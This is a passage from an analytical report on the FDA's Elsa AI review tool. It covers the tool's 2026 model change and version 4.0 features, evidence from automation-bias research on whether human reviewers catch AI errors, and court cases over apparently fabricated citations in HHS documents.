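On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reports. Anthropic had refused to give the Defense Department unrestricted use of its models, citing concerns about mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. HHS began cutting off access to Claude on 2 March. The employee who spoke to NOTUS could still reach Claude through Elsa that day, but a banner on an internal FDA website announced that Gemini would become Elsa's primary model.

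Hallucinations were not the reason the FDA changed models. Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool* reports that an HHS spokesperson confirmed the ban but had not answered questions about its effect on the FDA's work. The employee thought the switch would "wipe out 18 months of efforts" because the agency had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts. The employee also doubted that Gemini could analyse complex study reports.

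Chew and Yang argue in *Elsa's AI Model Migration* (2026) that a new model can change how the system retrieves, interprets and summarises documents, so the whole system needs testing again. They found little public information about how Deloitte would retest it. Chew and Yang advise drug companies, and their articles encourage those companies to be wary, but the argument is sound because a prompt that reliably gets one model to quote the right table may not work with another.

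The employee's pessimism about Elsa's change from Claude to Gemini may be misplaced. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.8 Flash did about twice as well as Claude Opus 5 at backing claims with sufficient quotations. This is limited evidence about Elsa, because the test measured a narrow skill, the FDA has not announced which version of Gemini Elsa uses, and the staff had been using an older Claude. Whether or not Elsa got worse, the change of model did not affect the basic causes of error.

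#### Version 4.0

On 6 May 2026 the FDA launched Elsa 4.0 and began connecting it to HALO, its merged data platform. "Previously, FDA staff would bring data to Elsa," Walsh said in the announcement. "Now, Elsa sits on top of our data." The new features affect different causes of error:

- The HALO connection makes it less likely that Elsa answers without a document because nobody uploaded it. It could also help with questions such as how many drugs of a certain class the FDA has approved for children, provided that Elsa queries a complete list instead of retrieving a few passages. A bigger collection also holds more near-matches, such as an old draft of a label or the file of a similar drug. FDA officials have described the data as "segmented by center", according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026), so a search may miss a relevant record in another center. Athni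 warns that an error in retrieval or synthesis can now spread through the review process instead of staying within one query.
- Web search should correct outdated answers, like the one that named Robert Califf as commissioner, and lets Elsa look up whether a paper exists. In 2025 Walsh had called exposing Elsa to the internet a "big security risk", and the FDA maintains that version 4.0 is "not connected to the internet" but reaches "refreshed secure web data". It does not explain what that data includes. If it includes recent scientific papers, some of them will contain invented references. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, conservatively estimates that papers in four large online collections gained 146,932 of these in 2025 alone. Elsa could then cite a real paper for a study that never took place.
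- Better search of large document collections, and the conversion of scanned pages into text, both address the missed appendix. Conversion can introduce small errors of its own, and a lost decimal point in a dose is not small in its effects.
- Custom agents are harder to assess, because the announcement does not define them. The term usually means a model with standing instructions for a recurring task, which it may carry out in several steps. Good standing instructions would help with vague requests. But if an agent misreads a table early on, the later steps build on the mistake, and the reviewer may only see the final document.

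None of these features stops the model from misreading a passage it is given or leaving out a warning. The announcement gave no accuracy figures for version 4.0, and it is unclear who would produce them now. Walsh and Makary have both left the agency, and *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) quotes Tala Fakhouri, an AI and regulatory strategy executive, as saying it is unclear who leads the FDA's agency-wide AI work.

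## Whether human checking is a sufficient safeguard

Document grounding does not prevent every error, so the FDA depends on its staff to catch the rest. Officials have made this argument since the launch, and parts of it are strong.

### The case for relying on reviewers

At the June 2025 conference where Walsh said that Elsa "can't hallucinate", he also explained why an error would probably be caught. FDA staff "know when something's coming up that's not right", he said, as Regulatory Focus reported. Several layers of colleagues then review their work, so the agency was unlikely to release anything that "hasn't been reviewed by a lot of eyes". Training and pop-up messages remind staff to verify Elsa's output, and its citations show them where to look.

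Elsa also has no power to make decisions. FDA officials told a 2026 food and drug law conference that AI was not making regulatory decisions, though they would not rule this out for the future, according to Hogan Lovells. When the agency launched version 4.0, it promised that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". That is a demanding safeguard if staff actually do it.

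There is some evidence that checking works. When Elsa made up a guidance document, the reviewer's colleagues went looking for it, as careful staff should. Reviewers also make mistakes without AI, so the fair comparison is between reviewers who use Elsa and those who don't.

Robert Califf, Makary's predecessor, supports using AI at the agency. He told NOTUS that the FDA had not taken full advantage of it under his leadership because of worries about conflicts of interest, and that the new leadership was stressing the right things. Califf wants AI to take over tedious tasks so that reviewers can spend more time working with companies and looking for signs of fabrication in the data they submit. But he said the technology has to be "evaluated and adjudicated all along the way".

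### How experts respond to wrong answers

Walsh's argument depends on experts noticing errors. Research on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it, gives reasons to doubt that they will.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references. Half the physicians got error-free recommendations, while the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

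Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The second group ranked the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the first group. Only half of the second group's cases contained an error, so the drop on those cases was probably larger than the average drop.

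These physicians had much of what the FDA relies on: expertise, training and the choice of whether to use the tool. About 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial has limits as evidence about Elsa. The comparison group had correct AI advice, so the results don't show that the physicians would have done better without AI. A useful tool should also be wrong much less often than the trial's three cases out of six. FDA reviewers also have months to assess an application, the company's documents to check against, and colleagues who read the result.

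Experience seems to help people catch an AI's errors, but not enough to make human checking a sufficient safeguard. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

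The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. A real tool that is usually right would build trust in a similar way. So if a new version of Elsa makes fewer errors, its users may become less likely to notice the remaining ones.

People are also less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so takes extra effort, according to an experiment with 2,784 participants cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. For Elsa's users, checking a citation likewise takes more work than accepting it.

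*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports evidence on the other side, from a trial in ordinary medical practice. The researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes which physicians had received a chatbot's assessment, and did little better than chance. This suggests that the physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot. The result is encouraging because they were treating real patients, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a false assessment.

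Adam Rodman of Harvard told BioSpace that having a person review everything sounds intuitive, but that according to most of the research "it's not that easy". *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) calls it an open question how reliably people can identify hallucinations. Nobody has published a measurement of how reliably FDA reviewers identify Elsa's.

### What a summary leaves out

Automation bias can also lead people to overlook things. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, where a professional follows wrong advice from an AI, from omission errors, where the professional fails to act because the AI did not prompt them to.

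Suppose Elsa summarises 300 reports of adverse events in people who took a new painkiller. The summary describes nausea and headaches, with a citation for each statement, but leaves out four reports of seizures. A reviewer who checked every citation would still not learn about the seizures.

Further layers of review don't help much if the later readers see only the reviewer's memo. Spot checks help a little, but a random sample of 30 of the 300 reports would contain none of the four seizures about two times in three. Searching all the reports for a standard list of serious harms would work better, if the reports use the expected words.

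### Six minutes, or extra vigilance

In his video announcing Elsa, Makary said a scientific reviewer had told him a job that used to take "two to three days" now took six minutes. But an FDA employee told CNN, as quoted by Futurism, "I waste a lot of extra time just due to the heightened vigilance".

Both could be right, because the time saved depends on how much of the output needs checking. Makary didn't say what the job was, or whether the six minutes included checking the result. Some of STAT's sources said Elsa did not save them much time, according to BioSpace.

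Makary and Deputy Health Secretary Jim O'Neill made the case for the tool again in a Washington Examiner op-ed, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They repeated the claim that it cut work from days to minutes, and wrote that they knew scientists found it helpful because the scientists told them so and thousands used it every day. This is reasonable evidence that staff like Elsa but poor evidence that it is accurate, since people who don't notice a tool's errors will also keep using it.

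Tiffany Branch, an FDA management official, gave the most specific figure, saying that AI tools let the agency process freedom of information requests roughly 85% more efficiently, Hogan Lovells reports. But that figure is for office work and doesn't measure how much time Elsa saves in scientific review.

#### A worked example

Even if few references are false, most documents can still contain one. Suppose, for illustration, that Elsa helps to draft documents with 40 references each, and that each reference independently has a 2% chance of being false. The chance that all 40 are sound is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so about 55% of the documents would contain at least one false reference.

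Suppose the agency produces 1,000 such documents. They contain 40,000 references, of which about 800 are false. If checkers catch 90% of the false ones, about 80 still get through.

A second checker who also caught 90% would reduce the 80 to eight, which is the best case for Walsh's argument about many eyes. But if the second checker assumes that a colleague has already looked up the references, most of the 80 will remain. The errors that the first person missed are also likely to be harder to spot.

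Checking a document with 40 references takes two hours at three minutes each. That would still leave a large saving if Elsa really cut a job of two or three days to six minutes, but if it saved only an hour on the draft, the reviewer would lose an hour overall. Three minutes is about enough to confirm that a paper exists and glance at its abstract. Checking whether the paper supports the claim can take much longer, and looking for omissions could mean repeating most of the original reading.

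### More use and fewer people to check it

The FDA depends more on human checking now than it did when Elsa launched. In June 2025 about 6,000 employees used Elsa in an average week, according to Walsh. In December the agency announced plans to expand its use of AI agents to support reviews of new products, inspections and administrative work. In April 2026 Kennedy told a House committee that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools to speed up drug approvals.

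Kennedy's figure is not directly comparable with Walsh's, because it covers only reviewers but counts their use of any AI tool. It also doesn't show how heavily they rely on AI. Still, AI use at the FDA is fairly clearly growing. Bilodeau cites a Bipartisan Policy Center study that found the number of AI uses the FDA reported rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025.

In November 2026, the FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs and was still rebuilding its drug and biologics divisions after the previous year's departures (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Athni warns that sudden cuts could leave the agency unable to validate Elsa's output consistently. Athni also worries that reviewers who rarely read the primary evidence may gradually lose the ability to recognise a wrong summary. This deskilling would weaken human checking even if the agency filled every job.

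Makary, Walsh and Sridhar Mantha, the acting chief information officer, have all left. Acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas said that AI remained a top priority. President Trump's nominee for commissioner, Heidi Overton, was still awaiting confirmation in November. The FDA has appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*, which should make it clearer who is responsible for Elsa.

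The new deputy commissioner would most need a measurement of how well checking works. The FDA's announcements about Elsa, its privacy assessment and the main press and legal coverage contain no accuracy test or audit of the tool, and no internal rule on how staff must verify its output. The agency may have such documents internally, but the public has only the assurance that experts verify everything. It doesn't know who checks what, how long they get, or whether they record their checks.

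The FDA could adapt the physicians' trial by planting known errors, including omissions, in Elsa's summaries of old applications and counting how many its reviewers catch. It could also give other reviewers the same applications without Elsa and compare the two groups' accuracy and time. James Zou of Stanford told BioSpace that the FDA, as the leading authority on evaluating medical AI, should be transparent about how it evaluates its own tools.

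### What a court would look at

An error that checkers miss can also hurt the FDA in court. When someone challenges an agency's decision, the judge reads the administrative record and asks whether the agency acted reasonably and explained itself, rather than deciding the scientific question independently.

*Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), decided by the US District Court for the District of Columbia, sets out when an agency's decision is "arbitrary and capricious", and so unlawful. The grounds include that the agency's explanation "runs counter to the evidence" before it, or that the agency "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". A misrepresented trial could lead the FDA to make the first error, and an omitted warning could lead it to make the second.

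Courts also judge an agency's decision only by the reasons the agency gave at the time. If the FDA justified a decision with a trial that doesn't exist, its lawyers couldn't substitute a real trial later. A court wouldn't necessarily overturn a decision because of one false reference if other evidence supported it, but the error would give a challenger an obvious first argument.

No such challenge over Elsa is publicly known. Two other cases involving the health department or its secretary show how nonexistent studies can end up in official documents, though nothing links either to Elsa.

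In May 2025 the White House published a report on Americans' health from Kennedy's "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) commission. *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, a Washington Post investigation carried by the Daily Herald, says that at least 37 of the report's 522 footnotes appeared more than once. Some footnotes named the wrong author, and several cited studies that did not exist. Some of the web addresses contained a marker associated with OpenAI's software. This suggests that Elsa was not the source, since it ran on Anthropic's Claude and had not yet launched across the FDA.

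The Hennepin County case concerns grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. In June 2026 HHS published new funding notices that required grant recipients to teach "body literacy", roughly an understanding of how the healthy body works. The notices cited seven articles in support. According to a declaration the plaintiffs filed, five could not be found as cited. Two seemed to be completely made up, and the other three had titles resembling those of articles in different journals.

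On 19 August Judge Christopher Cooper temporarily blocked the new policy. Cooper wrote that the notices cited studies that appeared "either not to exist or not to support the propositions", and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". That is a strong hint of AI use, but Cooper neither found that HHS had used AI nor named a tool. *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026) states in its headline that the judge found HHS "used fake sources", which is a stronger claim than the ruling supports.

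The policy had problems besides its citations. Cooper found that HHS had probably acted arbitrarily because its requirements were vague and it ignored contrary evidence and departed from earlier policy without explanation. The ruling is preliminary, pending a fuller review of the record.

Neither document went through the FDA's drug review process, which may well be more careful, and the number of people who read them before publication is unknown. Still, someone at HHS could have looked up all seven articles in about twenty minutes, at three minutes each.
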